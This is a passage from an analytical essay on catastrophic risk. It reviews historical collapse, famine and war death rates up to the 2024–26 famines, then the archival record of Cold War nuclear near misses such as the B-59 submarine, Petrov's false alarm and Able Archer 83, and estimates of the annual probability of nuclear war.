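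*Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, a 2021 review in *Nature* by Dagomar Degroot and colleagues, describes a bias of this kind in research on two cold periods. One began in the sixth century, and the other lasted from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth. Most of the research concentrated on disaster, but the team found many societies that coped by trading, changing their institutions, moving or taking advantage of the new conditions. In parts of the eastern Mediterranean, for example, the sixth-century cooling brought wetter winters that helped farmers. These cases show that collapse was avoidable, but Degroot and colleagues chose them to illustrate resilience, so they don't provide the missing ratio either.

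In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (*Nature*, 2024), Philip Riris and colleagues used a more representative sample. They compared radiocarbon records from 16 regions over 30,000 years and identified periods when a region had significantly fewer dates than expected from its long-term growth. They measured how far each population fell and how well it recovered. Populations that had already gone through more downturns tended to resist later ones better and recover more fully. Farming and herding made downturns more common but also improved recovery overall.

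Like other radiocarbon counts, the study's data can't separate death from emigration, or survivors' children from newcomers. "Recovery" could also take longer than a lifetime, so people who lived through the decline might not have seen it. If societies learn from repeated shocks, those today may deal well with familiar droughts and storms but would have no experience to draw on in an unprecedented disturbance.

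Archaeologists also disagree about what should count as collapse. Savage Minds' *questioning collapse* (2010) describes a book by critics of Diamond who prefer to speak of resilience, since Maya people and Easter Islanders are still alive. Diamond replied that it makes no sense to call a society resilient when all or most of its people ended up dead. Both sides have a point, because a culture can survive a catastrophe that kills many of its members and permanently ends their way of governing themselves. For example, nobody rebuilt the Maya city of Caracol, though millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

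### Do regional cases scale to the whole world?

All these collapses were regional. People far away carried on as before, and neighbours sometimes gained. Caracol may have grown early on by taking in people from the Mirador area, which most of its inhabitants had left by about the time of a severe drought in the second century. When Caracol failed, many of its people moved to coasts and rivers, where they could trade more easily. Archaeologists who dig only at the abandoned city can therefore mistake migration for the loss of a whole population.

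In his 2005 book *Collapse*, Diamond argued that humanity as a whole has no such refuge. The people of Rapa Nui had nowhere to flee and nobody to call on for help, and he thought the Earth was just as isolated in space. This part of his comparison doesn't depend on a crash in the 1600s. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter had reached a similar conclusion in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* in 1988. He argued that a modern country can no longer collapse alone, because other states would support it or take it over, so any new collapse would be global.

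The main reply, also found in Tainter's reasoning, is that the connections that spread shocks also let regions share losses. If ten regions grow equal amounts of food and one loses half its harvest, that region faces famine without trade. If all ten share their food, each loses only 5 per cent. Grain imports from the Baltic helped the Dutch Republic in a similar way, allowing it to prosper during the seventeenth-century crisis. Caracol's markets and Chichén Itzá's tribute may have done the same over shorter distances.

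The reply works only if most regions still have food to spare and are willing to part with it. If all ten lose half their harvests in the same year, trade can't make up the difference. Even a smaller shock could do great harm if governments banned exports in response, a danger that studies of the modern food trade examine directly. Connections between regions can also spread violence and disease, as when contact with the outside world brought slave raids and smallpox to Rapa Nui.

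Diamond's analogy is therefore strongest for a disaster that strikes most of the world's farmland at once, such as a nuclear winter or several simultaneous harvest failures. He illustrated it with the slow loss of one resource in one place, where it is weakest. The islanders lost nearly all their trees but still fed themselves because they had another way to grow food. People today have far more alternatives than the islanders had, but the world has no outside source of food if those alternatives fail together.

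## Death counts from famine and war

Written records allow at least a rough count of deaths from famine and war, whereas archaeologists can rarely tell whether the people who disappeared from a place died or moved away. By these counts, the worst years for both famine and war are well in the past. Between 1870 and 1970, people died in great famines (those that killed at least 100,000) at about 20 times the yearly rate since.

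### How historians estimate excess deaths

Excess deaths are the deaths in a crisis beyond those that would have happened anyway. If 300 people die in a town in a normal year and 1,000 in a famine year, the famine caused 700 excess deaths. Historians usually have to estimate both numbers, often from records kept for other reasons.

English parishes had to register baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538. A jump in burials could reflect an epidemic rather than hunger, so historians also look at grain prices. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes how the historian Bruce Campbell used prices to distinguish the two. Scarcity pushes up the price of grain, but if disease has killed many of the buyers, the price may stay roughly level even after a poor harvest. By this test, the last possible famine in England was in 1741–42. Parish registers can still undercount deaths, because they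 miss people who died on the road and because sometimes the priest who kept them died too.

For later famines, demographers can start from one census, add the births and subtract the deaths they would normally expect, and compare the result with the next census. The shortfall includes emigrants and babies who were never conceived, so treating all of it as deaths would exaggerate the toll. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed normal death rate. In China, which had about 650 million people in 1958, lowering that rate by one death per 1,000 people a year would add more than 3 million excess deaths to the estimate for the five years of the Great Leap famine.

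Early figures can be wrong in either direction. Journalists and other witnesses tend to guess high, and careful demographic work usually lowers their estimates. But many old famines left little or no record. Alexander Loveday, an early student of Indian famines, noticed in 1914 that historians mentioned famine more often as their accounts became more precise.

The best catalogue of modern famines comes from the World Peace Foundation, a research group at Tufts University. In *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025) explain that they removed a Rwandan famine of 1943–44 because an earlier source had apparently mistaken the number of people affected for the number who died. They also removed Iraq in the 1990s because later research found the estimates inflated. They raised the death toll for China's Great Leap famine from 25 million to 36 million. For Biafra,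 which tried to secede from Nigeria in the late 1960s, published estimates range from 100,000 to 5 million deaths, and the revised catalogue uses 1.3 million. They advise readers to treat it as a catalogue and draw only general conclusions from it.

### Two pre-industrial crises

In 1315 heavy rain fell across northern Europe from spring to autumn, and 1316 was also very wet. Seed rotted in the fields and hay wouldn't dry. English grain harvests were roughly 40 per cent below normal in the first year and worse in the second. In *The Great Famine* (1996), a standard account, William Chester Jordan estimates that about 30 million people lived in the affected area, which stretched from the British Isles to Poland.

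England had no parish registers yet, so historians estimate deaths from manor accounts, which list payments due when a tenant died, and from a few towns' burial records. Ypres, in Flanders, buried nearly 2,800 people at public expense between May and October 1316, perhaps a tenth of its population. Bruges lost closer to 5 per cent, possibly because its merchants could bring in grain by sea. Most estimates for England are between 10 and 15 per cent. If the whole region lost 10 per cent, about 3 million people died, or less than 1 per cent of humanity at the time.

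Historians agree that the weather ruined the harvests, but they dispute why so many people died. Tree rings suggest that 1314–16 was among the wettest three-year periods in Europe in 700 years. The economic historian Michael Postan thought the population had outgrown its land and was already close to hunger. Philip Slavin, in *Experiencing Famine in Fourteenth-Century Britain* (2019), puts more weight on hoarding, taxes and war with Scotland. Europe has come through other very wet periods without a comparable famine, so rain alone can't explain the deaths.

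The seventeenth-century crisis lasted much longer and was far more violent. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Central Europe, lost an estimated 15 to 40 per cent of its population during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). Disease killed more people than fighting. In China, drought and famine fed the rebellions that brought down the Ming dynasty in 1644, and the Manchu conquest followed. Losses there may have reached tens of millions, though the evidence is poor. Finland was at peace but still lost between a quarter and a third of its people when cold summers destroyed its harvests in 1695–97.

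Geoffrey Parker, in *Global Crisis* (2013), argues that a colder climate helped to cause these disasters and takes seriously claims made at the time that a third of humanity died. That seems too high for the whole world. Estimates of world population, which are partly guesswork, suggest that it stayed roughly level in the first half of the century. Other historians question the role of climate. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda argued in 2014 that the "Little Ice Age" in Europe was largely a statistical illusion, because smoothing random ups and downs in temperature can create what look like long cold periods. Climate historians replied with evidence from tree rings and glaciers. Even if they are right, the cold doesn't explain why the Dutch Republic prospered while its German neighbours lost so many people.

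*Global climate change, war, and population decline in recent human history*, by David Zhang and colleagues (2007), compared temperature reconstructions for 1400 to 1900 with records of wars, grain prices and population. Cold centuries had almost twice as many wars a year as the mild eighteenth century. The paper proposed that cooling reduced harvests, food prices rose, and war, famine and population decline followed.

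The sequence is plausible, particularly for farming societies with little food in reserve. But Zhang and colleagues smoothed their data over about 40 years, which leaves only a dozen or so independent periods in five centuries. Slow trends often move together by chance, and European wars also had religious and dynastic causes. Richard Tol and Sebastian Wagner found in 2010 that Europe had more conflict in colder periods, but that this relationship weakened in the industrial era. These findings concern cooling, so they are more relevant to famine after a nuclear war than to global warming.

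### Great famines since 1870

World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that great famines killed 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The population at risk was much larger in the second period. World population rose from about 1.3 billion to 3.7 billion over the first, averaging about 2.1 billion, and reached 8 billion by the end of the second, averaging about 5.8 billion. The yearly rates are therefore:

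- 1870–1970: 130 million ÷ 100 years ÷ 2.1 billion, or about 62 deaths per 100,000 people
- 1970–2022: 9 million ÷ 52 years ÷ 5.8 billion, or about 3 deaths per 100,000 people

China's Great Leap famine accounts for more than a quarter of the deaths in the first period. Without it, the earlier rate would still be about 45, or 15 times the later one. No plausible correction to the other estimates would reverse a difference that large.

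Starting in 1870 also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64), in which tens of millions may have starved. Ó Gráda considers 100 million a conservative estimate of famine deaths in the whole nineteenth century. The threshold of 100,000 deaths excludes smaller famines that were just as severe for the people in them. For example, a famine in Karamoja, Uganda, killed up to 21 per cent of the population in 1980 but doesn't count because it killed no more than 50,000 people.

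The size of great famines has fallen more than their frequency. About five began per decade before 1950 and about four per decade afterwards. Great famines have also shifted from Asia and Europe to Africa and the Middle East.

The famines of the 1870s followed one of the strongest El Niño events on record. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. The monsoon failed in India, where 5 to 10 million people died. The colonial government there cut relief rations and let merchants keep exporting grain. Drought in northern China killed another 9 to 13 million people. Together the two famines killed 1 to 1.7 per cent of the world's population.

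A similar drought in northern China in 1920–21 killed far fewer people, about half a million. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to better transport, which allowed relief to arrive quickly. But railways help only if someone is willing and able to send food. At the end of the same decade, famine killed an estimated 10 million people in north-west China while rival armies were fighting over the region.

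The Great Leap famine of 1958–62 was the deadliest in recorded history. Mao Zedong, China's leader, forced farmers into huge communes and demanded impossible increases in output. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took its share of grain based on those reports. When people tried to flee to the cities, militiamen stopped and beat them, according to *Tombstone*, a London Review of Books review of Yang Jisheng's history of the famine. Mao received a frank report on the starvation in October 1960. By early 1961 the government had reversed its policies and was importing grain.

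Demographic reconstructions put the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine at about 30 million, while the World Peace Foundation uses Yang's figure of 36 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, quoted in Econlib's *Mao's Great Famine* (2011), argues for at least 45 million and attributes 2.5 million of those to beatings and torture. Even 30 million would be about one in twenty Chinese people, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Deaths of 36 million would be 1.2 per cent of humanity, a share in the same range as the famines of the 1870s.

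### From harvest failure to politics and war

Drought contributed to the Great Leap famine, and China was one of the poorest countries in the world when it began, but the government's decisions turned hardship into mass death. Famine researchers now see politics as the main cause of most modern famines. The economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) did much to bring about this change. It argued that people can starve even when there is enough food, if they can't obtain it. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974, for instance, food available per person did not fall. Floods led people to expect a shortage. Panic buying and speculation then drove up prices, and labourers could no longer afford to eat.

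Sen later observed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning multiparty democracy, because voters and a free press punish governments that ignore hunger. The pattern has largely held, though there are exceptions under some definitions of "famine" and "democracy".

Alex de Waal, who directs the World Peace Foundation, goes further than Sen in blaming deliberate political acts such as laying siege, destroying farms and blocking aid. He and his colleagues find that most famines of the past 150 years accompanied war and that drought rarely caused one by itself. They also conclude that population growth is not a factor.

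Ó Gráda gives harvests a larger role, especially in the past. He disagrees with Sen about the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed 2 to 3 million people. Sen thought hoarding had turned a moderate shortfall into a disaster. Ó Gráda argues that food really was scarce and that the British authorities wouldn't admit it because their priority was the war. On either account, a government could have prevented most of the deaths.

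These findings make it harder to infer the condition of the environment directly from famine deaths. The death toll fell after 1970 even as people cleared forests and warmed the climate. It fell largely because there was more food, better transport and medicine, and fewer very large wars and murderous regimes. It could rise again for political reasons even if ecosystems stayed as they are.

### The famines of 2024–26

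Famine deaths have risen from their low point in the early 2000s. The World Peace Foundation counts as many deaths in the last five years of its data as in all of 1990–2000. In The Irish Times' *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* (2025), de Waal says famine returned about ten years earlier and calls the recent escalation "terrifying".

Sudan has the largest current emergency. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies and aid organisations, grades hunger from Phase 1 to Phase 5. It found that about 19.5 million Sudanese, or 41 per cent of the population, were in Phase 3 ("Crisis") or worse between February and May 2026. AllAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026) reports that 135,000 of them were in Phase 5 ("Catastrophe"). By October, El Niño had brought severe drought to more than half the country,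 according to IPC's *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026). AllAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports that surveys in two South Darfur camps found acute malnutrition in 38 and 30.8 per cent of children, both above the famine threshold of 30 per cent.

Nobody has a reliable death toll for Sudan. The best study, *War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab et al.), covers only Khartoum State in the first 14 months of the war, from April 2023 to June 2024. It compiled three lists of the dead from surveys and online obituaries and used the overlap between them to estimate how many deaths were missing from all three. For example, if two independent lists of 100 names have 20 names in common, each list has caught about a fifth of the dead, so the total is about 500. eNCA's *Sudan conflict deaths 'substantially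 underreported'* reports the study's estimate that more than 61,000 people died in Khartoum State, 26,000 of them from violence, while a group that monitors conflicts had recorded only 20,178 violent deaths in the entire country. The 61,000 includes people who would have died without the war. For all of Sudan, estimates of deaths from violence, hunger and disease reached 150,000 by 2025.

An improved official classification can also be misleading. In early 2026 the towns of Kadugli and Dilling no longer met the technical definition of famine. FEWS NET (2026), the American famine warning service, said this was partly because food could get in after the sieges of both towns were broken, and partly because so many people had already died or fled.

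The IPC confirmed famine in the area around Gaza City in August 2025. Supplies increased after a ceasefire that October, and by December no area was in famine. The IPC's *Humanitarian assistance drives food security and nutrition gains* (2026) placed all of Gaza in Phase 3 (Crisis) and projected that 1.4 million people, two-thirds of the population, would face Crisis or worse by the end of 2026.

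The World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?*, which de Waal wrote during the famine, shows how widely estimates vary. Doctors had attributed 269 deaths to malnutrition by 20 August 2025, but most famine victims die of infections or other conditions that hunger makes worse. Extending a household survey to that month gives about 12,700 excess deaths from causes other than violence. Other wars suggest at least one such death for every two violent ones, which would mean about 50,000 nonviolent deaths in Gaza. De Waal was confident only that the famine had killed more than 10,000 people.

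Famine declarations are a poor guide to how many people are dying. The IPC's famine threshold for deaths is two per 10,000 people a day, whatever the normal rate. Gaza's population is young and was fairly healthy before the war, so its death rate would have to rise about 21-fold to reach that level. Many people can also die in places that never qualify. In South Sudan in 2016–17, more than 98 per cent of the deaths occurred among people in Phases 3 and 4, below the famine level.

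FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), which the UN's food agencies published on 27 November, identified a risk of famine in 13 areas of Sudan through January 2027. In South Sudan, the latest analysis had found a risk in four counties through July 2026. The risk in Somalia had receded. Conflict was among the main causes of hunger in the five worst-affected countries: Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen. Funding for food and nutrition aid in these places fell 62 per cent, from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025.

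Famines in two places in the same year are not new, since India and China were both starving in 1877. The UN Secretary-General, quoted in World Food Program USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*, called famine in two conflict areas in one year "an unprecedented development". That may be true of the IPC's own declarations, which go back only to the early twenty-first century. At the average death rate of 1870–1970, famine would kill about 5 million people a year in today's population of 8.3 billion. Current tolls are uncertain, but nothing suggests they are close to that.

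### The deadliest wars

Wars are harder to rank than famines because the ranking depends on whether one counts total deaths or the share of humanity killed. The figures below are rough and include deaths from hunger and disease where historians have estimated them.

| War | Deaths | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests (13th century) | 30–40 million | 400 million | 8–10% |
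| Taiping Rebellion (1850–64) | 20–30 million | 1.25 billion | about 2% |
| First World War (1914–18) | 15–20 million | 1.8 billion | about 1% |
| Second World War (1939–45) | 60–80 million | 2.3 billion | about 3% |

The Second World War killed the most people, and the Mongol conquests killed the largest share of the world's population. However, the conquests lasted some 70 years and killed about 125 people per 100,000 a year, compared with about 500 in the Second World War, so the 1940s were probably more dangerous for someone alive at the time. The medieval figures are also very unreliable. China's An Lushan Rebellion, in the eighth century, sometimes appears near the top of lists of the deadliest conflicts because the census count fell from 53 million to 17 million, but much of the drop probably occurred because officials had lost track of taxpayers.

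Only the Mongol conquests may have reached the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe, and they took decades. Millions of victims of the Second World War starved, so war and famine deaths overlap and can't simply be added.

In 2024 the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Organised violence killed nearly 160,000 people that year, or about 2 per 100,000 people worldwide. That figure excludes deaths from hunger and disease, but even a rate several times higher would be far below that of the 1940s.

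### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Battle deaths fell from about 20 per 100,000 people a year in the early 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Pinker attributes the decline in violence to trade, democracy, international organisations and changing moral attitudes.

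The dispute is mainly about whether the risk of war really changed after 1945 or the world has just been lucky. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied two thousand years of conflicts and found that wars with more than 10 million deaths came more than a century apart on average, with no regular pattern. If the average gap were 130 years and the risk never changed, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without such a war would be about 54 per cent, so a peace this long is roughly what one would expect even if nothing had improved. Cirillo and Taleb also point out that a few huge wars account for most of the deaths, so an average taken over a period without one will be much too low.

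Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 after analyzing 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calculated that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller measured how often countries used force against those they could realistically fight, and how far wars escalated once they began. The use of force became less common after the Cold War, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

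Pinker could still be right. If the risk of a great war had halved in 1945, 81 years would be too short for these methods to detect the change. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used a different statistical model in 2020 and found that wars between states had become less deadly, probably from the mid-1960s. Pinker can also point to causes that dates and death tolls don't capture, such as the near-disappearance of wars of conquest between rich countries. Still, his critics are right that the decline in deaths is much better established than any decline in the danger of a very large war.

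### Low death counts and future danger

Famine and war both kill a much smaller share of humanity today than they did in the 1870s, the 1940s or around 1960, even after the recent increase. Humanity is therefore not closer to collapse than ever before, if "closer to collapse" means that more people are already dying from hunger or war.

Low counts are much weaker evidence about the future. A war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would now kill about 250 million. If such a war happened once every 500 years on average, it would add 500,000 deaths to the long-run yearly average, more than famine and organised violence together have typically killed in recent years. Yet the annual figures would include none of those deaths until the war began. They also don't reflect ecological damage already done, such as the overuse of groundwater, until the wells run dry.

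The Cold War is the clearest example of how poorly death counts can measure danger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might have started a nuclear war but killed almost nobody, while people were still dying that year in the last months of China's famine.

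## Archival evidence on how close the Cold War came to nuclear war

Historians judge how close the Cold War came to nuclear war from declassified orders and intelligence reports, ships' logs, memoirs, and interviews recorded decades later. These sources suggest that the Cuban missile crisis was very dangerous and that some other famous incidents were less dangerous than popular accounts claim. Nobody has found a reliable way to estimate the probability of nuclear war from this evidence.

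### The record of near misses

A near miss is an incident that might have led to nuclear war but did not. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) contains what may be the largest list of them. Its 60 entries also include the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far.

They also describe 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin. In six of them, a government knowingly launches the first nuclear strike because a crisis or a conventional war has escalated. In the other eight, it launches because it mistakenly believes it is retaliating. Four of these begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm, which might be caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a research rocket, human error or faulty equipment.

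An incident can be on Baum and colleagues' list without having come close to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm went off at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. The list counts this incident and the crisis itself as one entry each. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate a probability because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that.

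The list also has more American incidents than it should, because the United States has opened more of its files than other nuclear powers.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They kept the discovery secret for a week while they argued, and eventually chose a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

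Kennedy's advisers did not know how dangerous an invasion would have been. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. Americans learned only in 1992 that some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against a landing force. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman quotes Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, as saying that an invasion would "almost surely" have been met with nuclear weapons. McNamara was guessing what Soviet officers would have done, and the commander of the warheads, Nikolai Beloborodov, later said that only madmen could start a nuclear war.

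The most dangerous day was probably 27 October. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, which could have led to the use of nuclear air-to-air missiles. A Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, expected an invasion and urged Khrushchev to fire first if it came.

*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) shows that the Americans who managed the crisis disagreed widely about the odds of war. Kennedy told his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than 1 in 100, and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, said he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Any of them may have had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

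None of them knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. That seems to favour the higher estimates, but Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Kennedy and Bundy may already have allowed for such surprises. Scouras thinks the evidence now available could support either man's figure.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers tracked them and dropped small practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the message apparently never reached the crews. On 27 October, one of the submarines, B-59, ran out of battery power and had to surface among the ships hunting it.

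Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave his account to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still under water. He wanted to use the torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controlled himself, consulted two officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

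The other version comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, and from a talk Arkhipov gave in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes secret documents, has compared the accounts. In this version, B-59 had already surfaced when aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired past it. Savitsky, dazzled, thought the war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

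At a conference in Havana in 2002, the incident became a story about a single hero. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes the archive's director, Thomas Blanton, telling reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Many later retellings say Arkhipov vetoed a launch that the other officers wanted. Neither of the accounts above includes a veto, and some historians think B-59 was never close to firing.

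The sources are weak. Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and did not mention his own part. The commanders' report of December 1962 omits the incident. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that the commanders were hiding it, but they would also have left it out if very little had happened. The Russian files on the operation remain secret.

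Savitsky probably called for the torpedo in a moment of panic or anger that passed within minutes. That is still alarming, because his superiors in Moscow could not have stopped him. But a nuclear explosion at sea would not automatically have led to a full nuclear exchange. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the torpedo would have been used, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it, but this treats an outburst as a considered decision.

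### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge at a bunker near Moscow that watched for missile attacks. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, with the United States about to station new missiles in Europe. A satellite system reported an American missile on its way, then four more. It had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

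Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Accounts differ over what he did next. Chatham House, a London research institute, says he reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm. According to a document from the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify them.

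Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig explains on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's unit and a decision to launch. Podvig is certain that someone at one of them would have recognised the mistake. At worst, he thinks, the General Staff would have issued a "preliminary command", which readied the system to pass on a launch order. No missiles would have been launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

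A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) describes a Soviet doctrine of "launch on warning", under which the Soviet Union would fire its missiles before the enemy's landed. If the CIA was right, there was less protection against false alarms than Podvig believes. Even so, Soviet leaders would probably have wanted the radars to confirm the attack, and the radars could not have detected missiles that didn't exist. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, and the system most likely had other chances to catch the error. The same alarm during a crisis like that of 1962 would have been much more dangerous.

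### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held its annual Able Archer exercise, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were even worse by then, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The question is whether Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for preparations for a real attack and considered striking first.

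The main evidence that the 1983 Able Archer war scare might have led to nuclear war comes from American intelligence. Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence at the US Air Force's European headquarters that year, wrote a memo about the scare as he retired in 1989. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) describes the memo's main revelation, that intercepted signals showed the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert and begun "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had chosen not to respond with an American alert, and he wondered what might have happened if he had.

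His memo led to an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the board concluded that some Soviet forces seemed to have been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It warned that the United States might have unknowingly put relations "on a hair trigger". Two senior CIA officials called the Soviet air alert "worrisome". The 1983 exercise was unusual because NATO had changed its message formats and, for the first time, simulated the move from normal readiness to general alert.

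In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses files from former Soviet allies to argue that NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise did not bring the world close to nuclear war. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. Their spy at NATO headquarters found no sign of preparations for war. A Soviet general recalled that his side monitored NATO's nuclear communications every hour and expected to recognise a real order. The KGB computer analysis that many accounts describe as the source of the panic was still a research project, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

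Miles's best evidence is that the Politburo, the committee of top Soviet leaders, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended. Any decision to strike first had to involve the Politburo. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, also said the exercise never came up there. Miles defended his view that the war scare was a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), after the US State Department released the Perroots memo.

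The panel and Miles could both be partly right. The panel's evidence concerns Soviet forces, while Miles's mostly concerns leaders and intelligence services, and an air army can go on alert without its political leaders planning a war. A preventive Soviet strike therefore seems unlikely. The greater danger, as Perroots feared, was that each side would respond to the other's alert with a higher one. That escalation never began, so it is impossible to know how far it would have gone.

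The documents are also becoming harder to find. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including the Perroots memo, from its published history. The National Security Archive, which had been in court trying to obtain the original, still has copies.

### Were the near misses really close?

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, concludes that several incidents came very close to nuclear use and that individuals sometimes prevented it by ignoring their instructions. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since 1945 had come close to nuclear use. He credited cautious leaders and safeguards that worked as intended.

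They disagree partly about what counts as a safeguard. Suppose a false alarm has to pass five people, and the first one stops it. Tertrais would count the other four as barriers still in place. But if all five are looking at the same faulty screen during the same crisis, whatever fools one may well fool the rest. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of being fooled, the alarm gets past all five once in 100,000 times when their errors are independent, but once in 10 times when they all make the same mistake together.

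Tertrais has the better argument about Petrov, since the radars provided a separate check. His case is weaker on Cuba, where the captain of the submarine B-59 could have used a nuclear weapon while out of contact with Moscow, and where American planners didn't know about the warheads in place to repel an invasion. More files could support either side. The events on B-59 stayed secret for more than 30 years, so other serious incidents may still be unknown, particularly in countries with closed archives. But several stories have become less dramatic as historians learned more about them.

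### Estimates of the annual probability

Kennedy's odds were for a single crisis, but the formula for cumulative probability can convert them to a yearly risk over the 44 years from 1947 to 1991. A one-in-three chance becomes about 0.9 per cent a year, and an even chance about 1.6 per cent. These figures assume that the rest of the Cold War carried no risk and that the war Kennedy had in mind would have become nuclear.

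Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, took a different approach in 2008. As Baum and colleagues explain, he broke one route to war into steps and multiplied their probabilities:

- An event that could start a Cuba-type crisis: 0.06 a year, or three in 50 years
- The event becomes such a crisis: 1 in 3
- The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon: 0.1 to 0.5
- The first use leads to full-scale war: 0.1 to 0.5

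Hellman's result is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The first two numbers come from history, though from only three events, including the Cuban crisis. The last two are guesses, since neither step has happened, and they account for the whole width of the range. Scouras's table gives Hellman's range as 0.2 to 1 per cent because it covers only the risk up to the first use of a nuclear weapon.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could start by mistake. It uses American records of false alarms from 1977 to 1983, when single sensor systems produced 999 false warnings that officers had to check. Six of these went to the next level, a "threat assessment conference". A warning that still looked real after that would go to the president. In the model, false alarms occur at random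 at these rates, and each has some chance of moving up a level and eventually causing a launch.

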